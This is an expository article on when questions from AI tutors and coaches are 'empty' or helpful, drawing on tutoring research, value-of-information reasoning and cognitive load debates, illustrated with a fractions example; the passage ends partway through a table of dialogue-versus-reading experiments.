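# Empty Open-Ended Questions from AI Tutors and Coaches

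## What an empty question is

AI tutors and coaches are programs that help people learn a subject or think through a decision by talking with them. Most new ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many ask questions where a textbook would explain. Teachers have long done the same, often for good reasons. But a question is empty if the assistant asks it instead of contributing something useful that it could have offered, and answering it doesn't help the person make progress. For example, someone who wants help with a proof or a job offer is sometimes just asked "What do you think?"

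Suppose a pupil writes 3/4 + 1/6 = 4/10. The pupil evidently added the numerators (3 + 1) and the denominators (4 + 6). The right answer is 11/12, and a quick check shows that 4/10 is wrong because it is smaller than the 3/4 the pupil started with. The tutor has noticed all of this and is choosing between four replies.

The tutor could ask, "What do you think?" The pupil would learn nothing about fractions from this question and might not even realize that the answer is wrong. The pupil has already said what they think by writing 4/10. They would probably reply "I think it's 4/10" or "I don't know", and the tutor would still have the same thing to explain.

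"What do you notice about the fractions?" is a little better. If the pupil says "the bottoms are different", the tutor learns that the pupil sees the feature that matters. But the pupil could just as truthfully say that 3/4 is bigger, and has to guess which true remark the tutor wants. If the pupil doesn't mention the denominators, the tutor learns very little, because the pupil may know they differ and not think it worth mentioning.

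By contrast, "You added tops and bottoms. What would that rule give for 1/2 + 1/2?" names what the pupil did and supplies a case where the pupil can check it. The rule gives 2/4, which is one half, and most pupils who are learning to add fractions know that two halves make a whole. The tutor learns something from almost any answer. A bare "2/4" suggests that the pupil can follow the rule but hasn't seen the clash, so the tutor can next ask how big 2/4 is. An answer of "1" suggests that the pupil knows the sum from everyday life and never applied the rule. "2/4, but that's only a half" means the pupil is ready to hear about common denominators. A scaffolded question like this one builds on the problem and the person's error, and narrows the next step to one the person can take. It doesn't teach the pupil how to add fractions, so the tutor still has to do that.

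The tutor could instead explain the sum by converting the fractions to 9/12 and 2/12 and adding them to get 11/12. This gives the pupil the most information, but the tutor learns the least about what the pupil understands, at least until it sets another sum. Neither the explanation nor the scaffolded question is empty, and which one teaches more depends on the learner and the moment.

### Three conditions

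A question is empty when it comes in place of help the assistant could have given and three things are true of it:

1. The assistant has knowledge that would help the person.
2. The question uses none of that knowledge.
3. The answer does no work for either party. It would not change what the assistant says next, and producing it does not advance the person's thinking.

A rough way to check whether a question uses any knowledge is to see if it would fit equally well under different work. "What do you think?" would fit under a French translation or a chemistry problem, while the question about 1/2 + 1/2 makes sense only for a pupil who added the denominators. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its five-point scoring guide for tutoring chats, which marks a reply down for "generic filler" and gives the top score to a short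 question aimed at the student's specific error. In one worked example, a student has misread when a boy called Maxwell will be twice his sister's age. The tutor asks only at what point in time that will happen, and gets a five. A long, polished explanation that states the answer gets a one or a two. The lowest level is direct telling, and none of the five levels describes a reply that holds back the answer and offers nothing else, so the scores can't be read as a count of empty questions.

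One way to check whether a tutor uses the student's answer is to imagine two different answers and ask whether the tutor's next reply would differ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?*. They took real dialogues from a tutoring platform for middle-school science and prepared two versions of the student's message at the same point in the conversation, one correct and one wrong, or one showing understanding and one showing confusion. They give examples in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, produced much the same reply to both. They also scored how plainly each model's reply indicated whether the student was right, from 0 for a misjudgement to 1 for an explicit verdict. All fifteen models did worse with wrong answers than with right ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 on right answers but 0.43 on wrong ones. These models are now old and the figures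 may not be a good guide to current ones, but the paired design is still a good way to find out whether a tutor's reply depends on anything the student said.

### Hard cases

Whether a question is empty depends on more than its wording. Suppose the pupil had written 7/12. They could have subtracted 2/12 from 9/12 or made a slip in converting one of the fractions, and the tutor cannot tell which. "How did you get that?" is then the right thing to ask. It is a clarifying question, one whose answer changes what the tutor says next. The same question is close to empty for the pupil who wrote 4/10, because the tutor can already see how they got that answer, though spelling out the steps may help the pupil spot the mistake.

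A vague opening question is not empty when the tutor knows nothing yet about the pupil's problem. The transcripts of human tutoring in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) include "So what are you having problems with?", which names no topic. Students seldom raised a topic of their own, and usually did so only after an opening like this. The tutor has no relevant knowledge to hold back, and the answer decides what the session will cover. The same question becomes empty if the pupil has already pasted in the sum and the wrong answer.

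**A grieving user.** Someone writes that their mother died last week, and the assistant replies, "Would you like to tell me about her?" The assistant could have offered facts about bereavement or funerals but used none of them. Yet the person may want to talk, in which case answering the question is what they came for. This case fits the definition less well than the others do, because "advances the person's thinking" is an odd description of talking about a dead parent. The phrase has to be read broadly enough to cover putting a loss into words, but not so broadly that it covers asking "How are you feeling about that?" when a user wants to know how to register a death.

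A pupil asks for help during an exam, and the teacher, who knows the answer, says, "What do you think?" The rules forbid the teacher to help, so the teacher isn't withholding help they could give, and the question is not empty in the sense defined above. It is still a poor reply, and "I can't help you during the exam" would be more honest. AI tutors instructed not to reveal answers may look similar, but that instruction only stops them from giving 11/12. They can still help in many other ways, including by asking the question about 1/2 + 1/2, and they should.

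A tutor that can't do the sum has no answer to hold back. If it asks "What do you think?", it may be fairly inviting the pupil to work on the problem together, or it may be hiding its ignorance, which is a different fault from withholding an answer. More often, a tutor has partial knowledge. It may have the right answer but not know why the pupil went wrong, in which case it is sensible to ask about the pupil's reasoning.

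A pupil who hears "What do you think?" may, by luck, look again, see that 4/10 is less than 3/4, and fix the sum. The question was then not empty under a literal reading of the definition, because the definition depends on the question's effect. It works better to judge the question by what the tutor had reason to expect. Graesser and colleagues found that students caught their own errors only 2% of the time. That figure probably understates what students can do, because the tutors tended to correct them quickly, but it gives a tutor little reason to expect that a bare question will be enough.

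### Pumps, hints, prompts and assertions

Tutoring research has an older vocabulary for these moves. Much of it comes from AutoTutor, a family of programs from the University of Memphis that hold scripted conversations with students and imitate what human tutors do. When a student has not yet produced part of the expected answer, AutoTutor works through a sequence of moves, each giving away more than the one before. Applied to the fractions, the sequence looks roughly like this:

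| Move | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Asks for more without naming anything in the problem | "What should be the next step?" |
| Hint | Points to the step and asks the student to do it | "Can you write both fractions in twelfths?" |
| Prompt | Asks for one missing piece | "Three quarters is the same as how many twelfths?" |
| Assertion | States the information | "That's 9/12 and 2/12, which makes 11/12." |

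(A "prompt" in this sense has nothing to do with the written instructions that people give a language model, which also go by that name.)

Empty questions are most likely to turn up as pumps. A pump invites the student to say more without naming anything in the subject matter, and researchers have tested such content-free prompts on students. But a pump is not necessarily empty, because the tutor may use the answer to decide what to do next. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) adapts the four moves to a tutor for maths word problems, with GPT-4 writing the hints and prompts. Its pump is a fixed line, "What should be the next step?", which the program produces without calling the language model. If the student proposes a valid step, the tutor asks the student to carry it out. If not, the tutor gives a hint that names the step and asks for the calculation.

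They tested this on a simulated student, played by a second language model. In the version that called GPT-4 during the conversation, the student went through 129 solution steps and needed a hint on 88 of them. On the other 41, about a third, the pump was enough. A simulated student is a weak guide to how real children behave, but the results illustrate how a pump can separate the steps a student can manage alone from those that need help, in one short exchange. This only works if the tutor gives a hint when the pump fails. A tutor that responds with another pump is no longer using the student's answer, so its questions have become empty.

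The question about 1/2 + 1/2 doesn't fit neatly into the table. All four moves lead towards the correct answer, while that question addresses the rule that produced the wrong one. It is closer to the Socratic method, in which the tutor asks questions that let students discover their own misconceptions. Graesser and colleagues illustrate the method with a student who denies that the Cascade Mountains affect rainfall in Oregon. The tutor asks how the Andes can affect rain in the Amazon if the Cascades have no effect in Oregon. The tutor has to know that the student's claim is wrong to ask this question, even though the tutor never says so.

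### What human tutors ask

Graesser and colleagues looked for that method in ordinary tutoring and found almost none of it. They analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and 22 in which high-school students tutored 7th graders in algebra. None of the tutors was an expert, which is typical of tutors in schools. The tutors asked 80% of the questions in a session, about 104 an hour. About 19 of those were why, how or what-if questions that called for real reasoning.

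Only 2% of the questions fully specified what the tutor was asking. Half had a low degree of specification, meaning that the tutor left out words and relied on the student to supply them. Students asked what the tutor meant after 17% of the least specified questions, and never after the fully specified ones.

That 50% is not a rate of empty questions. "What did they do there?" is vague on the page but may have been clear to two people looking at the same marker board. More importantly, after asking a question, the tutors worked on the answer with the students, for a median of five turns in research methods and ten in algebra, and supplied more of it than the students did.

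The closest thing to an empty question in these transcripts comes at the end of such an exchange. When tutors checked whether a student had followed, 92% of the time they simply asked something like "Do you understand?" or "Okay?" The replies carried almost no information. Students who finished the course with an A said yes 46% of the time, B and C students a little over 60%, and the weakest students 52%. Those who said they did not understand tended to be the better students. In one algebra session, a student said more than once that word problems were no trouble. The tutor spent a minute setting one anyway and discovered a difficulty that asking had not revealed. The student replied, "I can't write the equations."

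The transcripts also suggest when a pump is appropriate. Tutors tended to pump after a vague answer, and students who got a pump at that point went on to give a completely correct answer 26% of the time. This shows that some vague answers hide real knowledge, but without a comparison with students who got a hint instead, it doesn't show that pumping is the best way to bring that knowledge out. In exchanges about the harder questions, tutors gave a partly or fully correct answer in their next turn 81% of the time after an answer with errors, against 58% after a vague one. Student errors prompted only 5% of all the questions tutors asked. The pupil's 4/10 is definite and wrong, but "What do you think?" treats it as merely incomplete. An ordinary tutor with no training would probably have supplied some of the correct method.

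Human tutors fall into these habits without anyone planning them, whereas a developer gives a language model its tutoring role on purpose. Usually the developer writes instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Some developers also train the model further, either on examples of good tutoring or, as Neagu and colleagues describe, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, for example, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a maths problem, the correct equation and an explanation of it, then instructed it to withhold the answer and guide the learner "through a series of scaffolded questions". A tutor set up this way has the relevant knowledge from its first turn. Whether a tutor has that knowledge is often the hardest thing to establish from a chat log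 alone.

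## When a question helps more than an explanation

A tutor that knows what would help can simply say it, so it needs a reason to ask a question first. The tutor might learn something from the answer that improves its next reply, or the learner might gain something from the effort of answering. Many good questions do both, but a question can be worth asking even if it does only one.

### Asking to find out

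Decision theorists have a standard way to judge a question by the information it brings in. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966, and apply it to assistants built on language models. The assistant estimates how good its best reply would be if it replied now. It then estimates how good its best reply would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and subtracts the cost of asking. It should ask only if the second figure is higher. In symbols, the assistant asks if

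Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − c > V(b)

Here b is what the assistant currently believes about the person, and V(b) is the expected value of its best reply given that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, each with probability p(y), and b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing y. The burden of asking, c, is mostly the time and patience it takes from the person.

The pupil who wrote 7/12 for 3/4 + 1/6 either subtracted instead of adding or made a mistake converting one of the fractions. Suppose an explanation that matches the mistake is worth 10 points to the pupil, a mismatched one is worth 2, and asking a question first subtracts 1. If the tutor is 90% sure that the pupil subtracted, explaining that mistake straight away is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points. A question that reveals the cause for certain leads to a matching explanation, for a total of 10 − 1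 = 9, so the tutor should explain without asking. If the two causes are equally likely, explaining straight away is worth only 6, while asking is still worth 9. But a question that leaves the tutor as unsure as before only loses a point, because the tutor still has to make the same guess.

| Odds on the two causes | Explain now | Ask a question that separates them | Ask a question that separates nothing |
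|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 9.2 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 50/50 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

With these numbers, the tutor should explain if it is more than 87.5% sure of the cause and ask if it is less sure. The tutor can reach the same result by comparing how much it expects to lose by replying without knowing the cause, which is 0.8 at 90/10 and 4 at 50/50, with the value lost by asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the first quantity, called expected regret, to model when people ask and when they act. The tutor could also give a short reply that covers both causes. If that reply is worth 8, it beats asking whenever asking loses more than 2.

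The threshold depends on the stakes. If a mismatched explanation would confuse the pupil badly enough to be worth −10, explaining at 90/10 would be worth only 8, and the tutor should ask instead. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the penalty for a wrong medical diagnosis was ten times that for a wrong guess in an animal guessing game, while the penalty for asking a question was the same in both. Their assistant kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after an assistant with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

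An answer can also be informative without being useful. Suppose the tutor is 80% sure that the pupil subtracted, and asks a question whose answer points to the true cause four times out of five. One answer makes the tutor 94% sure and the other lowers that to 50%. Either way, explaining subtraction is still as good as any other reply, so the question has taken up the pupil's time without improving the tutor's reply. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a simpler limit: an answer cannot have positive information value if it changes no belief, permission or value of a later action.

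*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little value in itself may be useful because its answer makes a better next question possible. This can justify some broad opening questions, such as "Which part are you stuck on?", but not asking one broad question after another, since at some point an answer has to change the help the person gets.

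An assistant can find a useful question by first identifying what it is unsure about. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model a list of possible interpretations of a request, each with a probability. The model must write one sentence about what information is missing before it writes its questions. For the pupil with 7/12, that sentence might be "I need to know whether they added or subtracted," which would make an empty question like "What do you think?" unlikely.

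Dong and colleagues also compared the value-of-information rule with simpler policies, including asking a fixed number of questions. They ran a mixture of the animal game and medical diagnosis on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The best fixed number was fifteen when the penalty for each question was very low, five when it was moderate and zero when it was high. An instruction to ask a set number of questions before helping is therefore likely to be wrong for most conversations. At the moderate penalty, the value-of-information rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But it lost to the best alternative at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it did worse than never asking. The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty and how much an answer would reduce it. The questions came from a prepared set with closed answers such as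 yes or no, so the results don't show how well a model can judge an open-ended question.

### Asking so that the learner does the work

So far, the pupil has only been a source of information. A tutor also wants the pupil to learn, and people often learn by producing an answer themselves. To allow for this, add a term L for what the learner can expect to gain by answering. The tutor should then ask if

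Σ p(y) × V(b_y) + L − c > V(b)

In the 90/10 case, asking the question that separates the two causes is the better choice when L is above 0.2. A question that gives the tutor no information is the better choice only when L is above 1, whatever the odds. So a tutor that already knows what went wrong may still be right to ask, if the pupil gets enough out of answering.

One source of this gain is self-explanation. People tend to learn more from a text or a worked solution if they explain it to themselves as they go. *Prompted Self-explanation*, from the research centre LearnLab, includes some of the prompts that researchers have used to encourage this, such as "What new information does each step provide for you?" That question would fit any worked solution in any subject, but it can still help because the learner has a correct step to explain. A pupil who is asked "What do you think?" about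 their own wrong sum does not.

It is less clear whether learners benefit from producing an explanation or just from having one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. In the first, Brown and Kane (1988) told children a story about animal mimicry. They asked some of the children why a furry caterpillar would want to look like a snake, and told others the rule that some animals look scary to avoid being eaten. Of the children who worked out the answer, 85% could answer a similar question about new stories, compared with 45% of those who heard the rule. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because the 85% excludes the minority who never worked out the first answer, and the children who were told the rule may not have paid much attention. In the other experiment, Lovett (1992) found that students learning to count permutations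 and combinations did better with the experimenter's explanations than with their own. Lovett attributed this to the higher quality of the experimenter's explanations.

Robert Hausmann and Kurt VanLehn tried to separate the two possibilities with 104 physics students at the US Naval Academy. The students studied worked examples about electric fields, some with the reason for each step and some without, and were asked either to explain each step to themselves or to paraphrase it. Those who explained the steps made fewer errors and asked for less help on the practice problems, both in this unit and in a later one on magnetic fields. Including the reasons in the examples made no difference in the later unit. The benefit of self-explaining was not reliable on an exam problem about a week after training.

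These preliminary results suggest that what learners do with an explanation matters. But every student could see a correct solution, so the experiment did not test the choice a tutor faces between asking and telling. The students were also well prepared. Hausmann and VanLehn's theory predicts that under-prepared students would learn more from the ready-made explanations, but they had not yet tested this.

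Questions can also help by making learners retrieve what they know. Recalling a fact usually makes it easier to remember later than rereading it does, which is why quizzes help people learn as well as measure what they know. But the fact has to be in memory already, and the question has to help the learner find it. "What do two fractions need before you can add them?" prompts the pupil to recall common denominators. A pupil who has never understood common denominators can't retrieve them, whatever the question. "What do you think?" doesn't point to any particular fact, and the easiest thing to recall is the rule the pupil has just used.

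### The case for telling

The strongest theoretical reason to explain first comes from cognitive load theory, a theory of learning based on the limits of working memory, where people do their conscious thinking. According to *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006), people lose almost all new information within about 30 seconds if they don't rehearse it. They can hold four to seven new items at once, and can perhaps work with only two or three. These limits largely disappear for things people have already learned. For example, when finding a common denominator for 3/4 and a fraction in sixths, someone used to fractions sees that 3/4 is 9/12 and has plenty of attention left. A beginner has to keep both fractions in mind while looking for a number that 4 and 6 both divide into, then convert each one without forgetting the other.

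Searching for a method uses the same limited working memory that a beginner needs to learn it, so people can work on problems for a long time, and even solve them, while learning almost nothing they can reuse. A worked example removes the search and lets the learner concentrate on why each step follows from the last. In 1985 Sweller and Cooper found that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems, and other researchers have since found the same in many subjects. But Kirschner and colleagues note that a badly laid-out example can burden working memory as much as searching for the solution does, and a long, rambling explanation from a chatbot might well do the same.

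The benefit of an explanation shrinks as learners gain knowledge and eventually reverses. For someone who can already do a sum, reading an explanation of it is extra work, and they learn more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, not a professional's command of a field. A surgeon asking about a rental contract is probably a novice, and a pupil can be an expert at adding fractions with the same denominator but a novice when the denominators differ.

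### The dispute over minimal guidance

Kirschner and colleagues concluded that several popular teaching methods, such as discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry learning, were bound to do badly because they leave novices to find things out for themselves. Their evidence included a 1989 review by Clark of about 70 studies. In some of these, weaker students who received little guidance scored lower after the teaching than before it. Clark also found that less able students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it, even though they learned less. This is a reason to be careful about judging an AI tutor's teaching by user ratings.

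Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, agreed that little evidence supported unguided teaching but denied that problem-based and inquiry learning were unguided. In problem-based medical courses, students work in groups on a patient's case. A facilitator presses them to explain their reasoning, and a whiteboard lists the facts, their hypotheses and what they still need to learn. The teacher may give a short lecture when the students find they need one. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues cited a 2003 meta-analysis in which students on such courses did about as well as others on tests of factual knowledge and moderately better at applying what they knew.

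In an experiment by Schwartz and Bransford (1998), some students tried to explain the results of real memory experiments before hearing a lecture on memory. They learned much more from the lecture than students who had not worked on the data. If that holds generally, a tutor might do best to ask a good question first and then explain.

Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007), in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The other students had seen only a summary of the results, so the groups differed in the information they had as well as in what they did with it. A fair test would give everyone the data and give one group a finished analysis. They made a similar objection to a 1989 experiment on osmosis. Students who first discussed why red blood cells burst in pure water and shrink in salt water learned more from a text than students who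 had discussed something unrelated, but no group received the blood-cell problem together with its solution.

Both objections are reasonable, but they show only that these experiments leave the question open. Sweller and colleagues had not run those comparisons when they predicted that the fully guided groups would do better. They relied on worked-example research, which mostly compares studying a solution with solving the problem. That research therefore doesn't settle whether a short, well-guided attempt makes the explanation that follows more useful.

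Neither side defended leaving a novice without guidance, as an empty question does. The studies compare lessons or whole courses, though, so they offer little evidence of how much a single vague question sets a pupil back. If the tutor gives a proper explanation in its next message, the pupil may have lost only a minute.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how to balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. As Neagu and colleagues put it, withholding help can turn being stuck into a productive struggle, but it can also frustrate students into looking for a way around the tutor. Direct help supplies what is missing but can encourage shallow learning. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, resolving the dilemma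 requires finding out how the best level of help varies with the goal of the teaching and what the student already knows, rather than showing that one side is right.

No ratio of questions to explanations can be right for everyone. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a pupil gains 6 points by working out a step with no help, 5 by working it out with a hint, 4 by reading an explanation, and 1 by trying and failing. Whether it is best to ask, hint or explain then depends on the pupil's chance of success.

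| Pupil | Chance of success alone / with a hint | Question alone | Question with a hint | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used common denominators | 5% / 30% | 1.25 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Has met them but doesn't think to use them | 20% / 80% | 2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Knows the method and was careless | 90% / 95% | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4 |

Each pupil needs something different, so a tutor that always asks or always explains would be wrong for at least two of the three. The same pupil may also move from the top row to the bottom one within a session. The right response depends on the person's goal too. A cook who needs to know how much flour 3/4 of a cup and 1/6 of a cup make together isn't trying to learn fractions, so the tutor should just give the answer.

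A tutor has to know which row the pupil is in to use any of this, and often it doesn't. It can ask a question to find out. "Is 4/10 more or less than 3/4?" takes a few seconds to answer and helps distinguish a pupil who was careless from one who can't yet compare fractions.

### Novices and experts

The theories predict fairly clearly that an empty question will do less for a novice than almost any specific help. The tutor learns nothing by asking the beginner who wrote 4/10 such a question. The beginner has no correct method to retrieve and no worked solution to explain, and searching for one uses up the attention needed to learn it. L is therefore close to zero. On the earlier scale, the question reduces the value of the tutor's explanation from 10 to 9. Three more questions like it would reduce the value to 6, and probably lower, since people lose patience.

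The same question can work well for an expert. Someone who adds fractions every day and wrote 4/10 in a hurry may only need a reason to look again, and an explanation of common denominators would waste their time. The question isn't empty in that case, because the tutor has good grounds to expect it to help.

Experts are more likely than beginners to have already done the thinking when they get a truly empty question. For example, an engineer might describe two designs for a bracket, explain why the second looks better, and ask whether it has any known weaknesses. The assistant could warn that brackets of that shape tend to crack at the inner corner, but instead it replies, "What do you think?" The engineer has already answered that question, and writing the answer out again is unlikely to teach them much. The question shouldn't harm their understanding of brackets, as it might harm a beginner's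 confidence with fractions, but it leaves them unaware of the cracking problem.

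## Experiments with human tutors and early tutoring software

In one experiment, Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001, *Learning from human tutoring*) told tutors to stop explaining and gave them a list of vague prompts to use instead, including "What do you think?" These tutors' students learned about as much as students who had ordinary tutoring. The result makes it hard to condemn vague questions altogether, though in theory an empty question should teach a novice almost nothing.

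### Prompting instead of explaining

The 11 tutors were college students of nursing and biology. They knew the subject, the human circulatory system, but had no tutoring experience. Each first taught one eighth-grader, aged about 13, in any way they liked. Tutor and student worked through an 86-sentence textbook passage that both had already read once. A week later, each tutor taught a different eighth-grader from the same passage, with instructions to hold back explanations, feedback and extra information. The researchers gave them 69 examples of content-free prompts, such as "What's going on here?", "Anything else?" and "Why?" Both kinds of session lasted about 1.8 hours.

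| | Ordinary tutoring | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations by the tutor, per session | 327 | 7 |
| Feedback statements by the tutor | 94 | 44 |
| Prompts and hints by the tutor | 31 | 100 |
| Statements by the student | 206 | 375 |
| Test: facts stated in the passage | 64% | 65% |
| Test: points that combine several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Test: questions that need a correct picture of the whole system | 35% | 33% |
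| Test: everyday health questions | 31% | 41% |

None of the four differences in test scores was reliable once the researchers adjusted for the students' reading ability and prior knowledge. The students also drew the path blood takes around the body. None of them drew it correctly before the sessions. Afterwards, 8 of the 11 students who had ordinary tutoring and 7 of the 11 in the prompting sessions drew it correctly.

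With only eleven students per group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) or more. Researchers express effects in SDs so that they can compare results on different tests, and 1.2 SD is the distance between an average student and one who scores higher than almost 90% of the class. Prompting could therefore have been a good deal worse or better than explaining without the study detecting it.

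The tutors had also already taught the passage once before they ran the prompting sessions. The two groups of students started at different levels. When students were asked to define 21 terms, scores rose from 22% to 45% in the prompting sessions and from 13% to 46% in the others.

Ordinary tutoring was also not a very high standard to match. For about a third of the sentences, the tutor began explaining as soon as the page turned, before the student had shown any need for it. Chi and colleagues found little sign that these explanations addressed what a student had misunderstood. Still, a student heard more than 300 explanatory statements in an ordinary session, compared with seven in a prompting session. If a tutor's explanations were essential, students in the prompting sessions should have fallen far behind.

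### Where the information came from

The tutors largely ignored the list. Only about 27% of their prompts were content-free, and the other 73% mentioned something in the subject. One tutor asked, "What does blood do?" Another, talking about the lungs, asked, "And what would you expect to be passed back and forth?" The student can infer from that question that something moves in both directions, but still has to work out that it is oxygen and carbon dioxide. The experiment therefore mostly tested specific questions, many of them scaffolded.

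Questions that named something in the subject were not always useful. One student read that the septum divides the heart, and the tutor asked what a septum was. The student didn't know. The tutor said, "No pressure, no pressure," and asked the student to read the next three sentences. The question had exposed a gap in the student's knowledge. The tutor could have filled it in a few words, by saying that the septum is the wall between the two sides of the heart, but was under instructions not to explain.

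Most of the facts probably came from the passage. Students read about 100 statements aloud from it per prompting session, compared with 12 in ordinary tutoring. Good readers also did much better than weak readers in the prompting sessions. The correlation between reading ability and test scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 across the four kinds of question, whereas in ordinary tutoring it was close to zero for three kinds and 0.31 for the fourth. With 11 students these figures are rough, but they make sense if students in ordinary tutoring got much of their information from the tutor, while those in the prompting sessions had to get it from the passage. Weak readers would then lose the most when a tutor stops explaining.

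Explanations did help where they contained the answer. In the ordinary sessions, nine of the tutors happened to state the answers to some of the test questions. Their students earned 75% of the points on those questions, while the students whom the same tutors later prompted earned 44%. Since the two groups had similar scores overall, the prompted students must have scored higher on the other questions.

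An earlier experiment, by Chi and others in 1994, comes closer to testing content-free prompts by themselves. An experimenter took 14 students through an almost identical passage, asking questions such as "What else does it mean to you?" Another 10 students read the passage twice. Chi and colleagues report that the prompted students scored 0.37 SD higher, with a larger advantage on the harder questions. The prompts were largely content-free, so the experimenter needed no teaching skill to use them.

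These prompts were vague but not empty, because each came just after the student had read a correct sentence about the heart, which gave the student something worth explaining. The self-explanation prompts for worked solutions did the same.

Asking students to judge their own understanding seems to have been less useful. In the ordinary sessions, students who commented unprompted on what they understood or didn't understand did much better on all but the easiest questions, with correlations of about 0.8. Students' replies to questions like "Did you understand that?" were not reliably related to what they learned. The unprompted remarks may simply be a sign of a good student, in which case a tutor can't produce the same benefit by asking for them.

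### Socratic and didactic tutoring

*A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001) compared two ways of responding to students' mistakes. Twenty university students with little or no background in electronics took a web-based course on basic electricity, in which they read lessons, answered questions and built circuits on a simulated workbench. One human tutor watched their screens and typed messages, usually after a mistake. The tutor tried to draw out the correct reasoning from half the students through questions, giving away as little as possible, but gave the other half an explanation first and then asked questions about it.

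Both kinds of session used scaffolded questions. In one Socratic exchange, a student had tried to measure a voltage across a closed switch, where there is none. The tutor asked whether the switch was a source, like a battery, or a load, like a bulb. The student said it was a source. The tutor asked, "Why do you say that?" and the student replied that no energy flows when the switch is off. The tutor agreed, then asked whether the switch causes the electricity to flow or only lets it through. After a few more questions, the student worked out where to attach the leads.

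"Why do you say that?" is also on Chi and colleagues' list of content-free prompts. Here the student's answer showed that they had confused letting current through with producing it, and the tutor's next question addressed that confusion.

In the didactic example, the tutor explained at length that there must be a difference in charge between the two leads, and gave a battery and a light bulb as places to find one. When asked where to put the leads, the student said, "to the light bulb, it seems to be my only source". The tutor replied, "Right." The student had picked a correct place but had apparently called the bulb a source, when it is a load, and the tutor did not correct this. The explanation had made it easy to give an acceptable answer without understanding why it was correct.

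The students in the Socratic group learned more on average. On a scale that combined 47 rules about electricity, their scores rose from 10.4 to 27.5, while those of the didactic group rose from 14.3 to 25.5. The difference in gains was about 1 SD, which would be very large if it were real, but it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. By chance, the Socratic group also scored about 200 points higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test. When Rosé and colleagues adjusted for this, using the 17 students whose SAT scores they had, the advantage became weaker. The result justifies a bigger study, but it provides little evidence about empty questions, because the tutor in both groups knew what each question was for.

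### "Why" questions and longer answers

The didactic sessions had about 70% as many open-ended questions, such as "why" and "how", as the Socratic sessions. In *The Role of Why Questions in Effective Human Tutoring*, Rosé, Bhembe and colleagues (2003) studied typed physics tutoring and found that students who wrote more words per turn tended to learn more. This gives some support for asking "why" questions, since they usually call for longer answers than questions a student can answer with "yes" or "the battery".

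However, *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) points out that a motivated or fluent student might both write more and learn more, whatever the tutor asks. The result also doesn't distinguish a "why" about a particular step from a bare "Why?" A developer who took it as a reason to make students write as much as possible could easily build an assistant that asks empty questions.

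A good question can help even when the student doesn't have to answer it. VanLehn and colleagues describe an experiment by Craig and others in which students either talked with a computer tutor or watched it give a lecture with the same content. Both groups learned about the same amount. When the researchers added deep questions to the lecture, the students who watched it learned more than those who had talked with the tutor. The questions may have added information or directed attention to what mattered, and "What do you think?" could not do either.

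### Dialogue compared with reading

VanLehn and colleagues measured how much talking with a tutor adds to reading the same material. In most of their seven experiments, every student first wrote an answer to a physics problem, such as whether the force is greater on a light car or a heavy truck when they collide. Some students then discussed their answers with a human tutor or one of two programs, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor. Others read short texts covering the same points and corrected their answers themselves. At the end of each problem, everyone saw a model answer.

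The questions in these dialogues were scaffolded. If a student doubted that the car exerts a force on the truck, Why2-Atlas could ask whether the car might dent the truck. If the student still said no, the program explained that a heavy enough car could dent a soft part of the truck and must therefore exert a force on it. Both programs stated a point themselves if they could not get the student to produce it.

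| Experiments | Students | Material written for | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Had studied college physics | Students at that level | Short texts and written answers | No reliable difference |
| 2 | Had studied college physics | Content not fully matched | Reading a textbook only | Dialogue better |
| 4 | Novices | Students with college physics | Short texts and written answers | Dialogue better |
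| 5 | Novices | Students with college physics | Short texts and written answers | Human tutor better, but only for the weaker students |
| 6 and 7 | Novices | Novices | Short texts, with or without written answers | Almost no difference |

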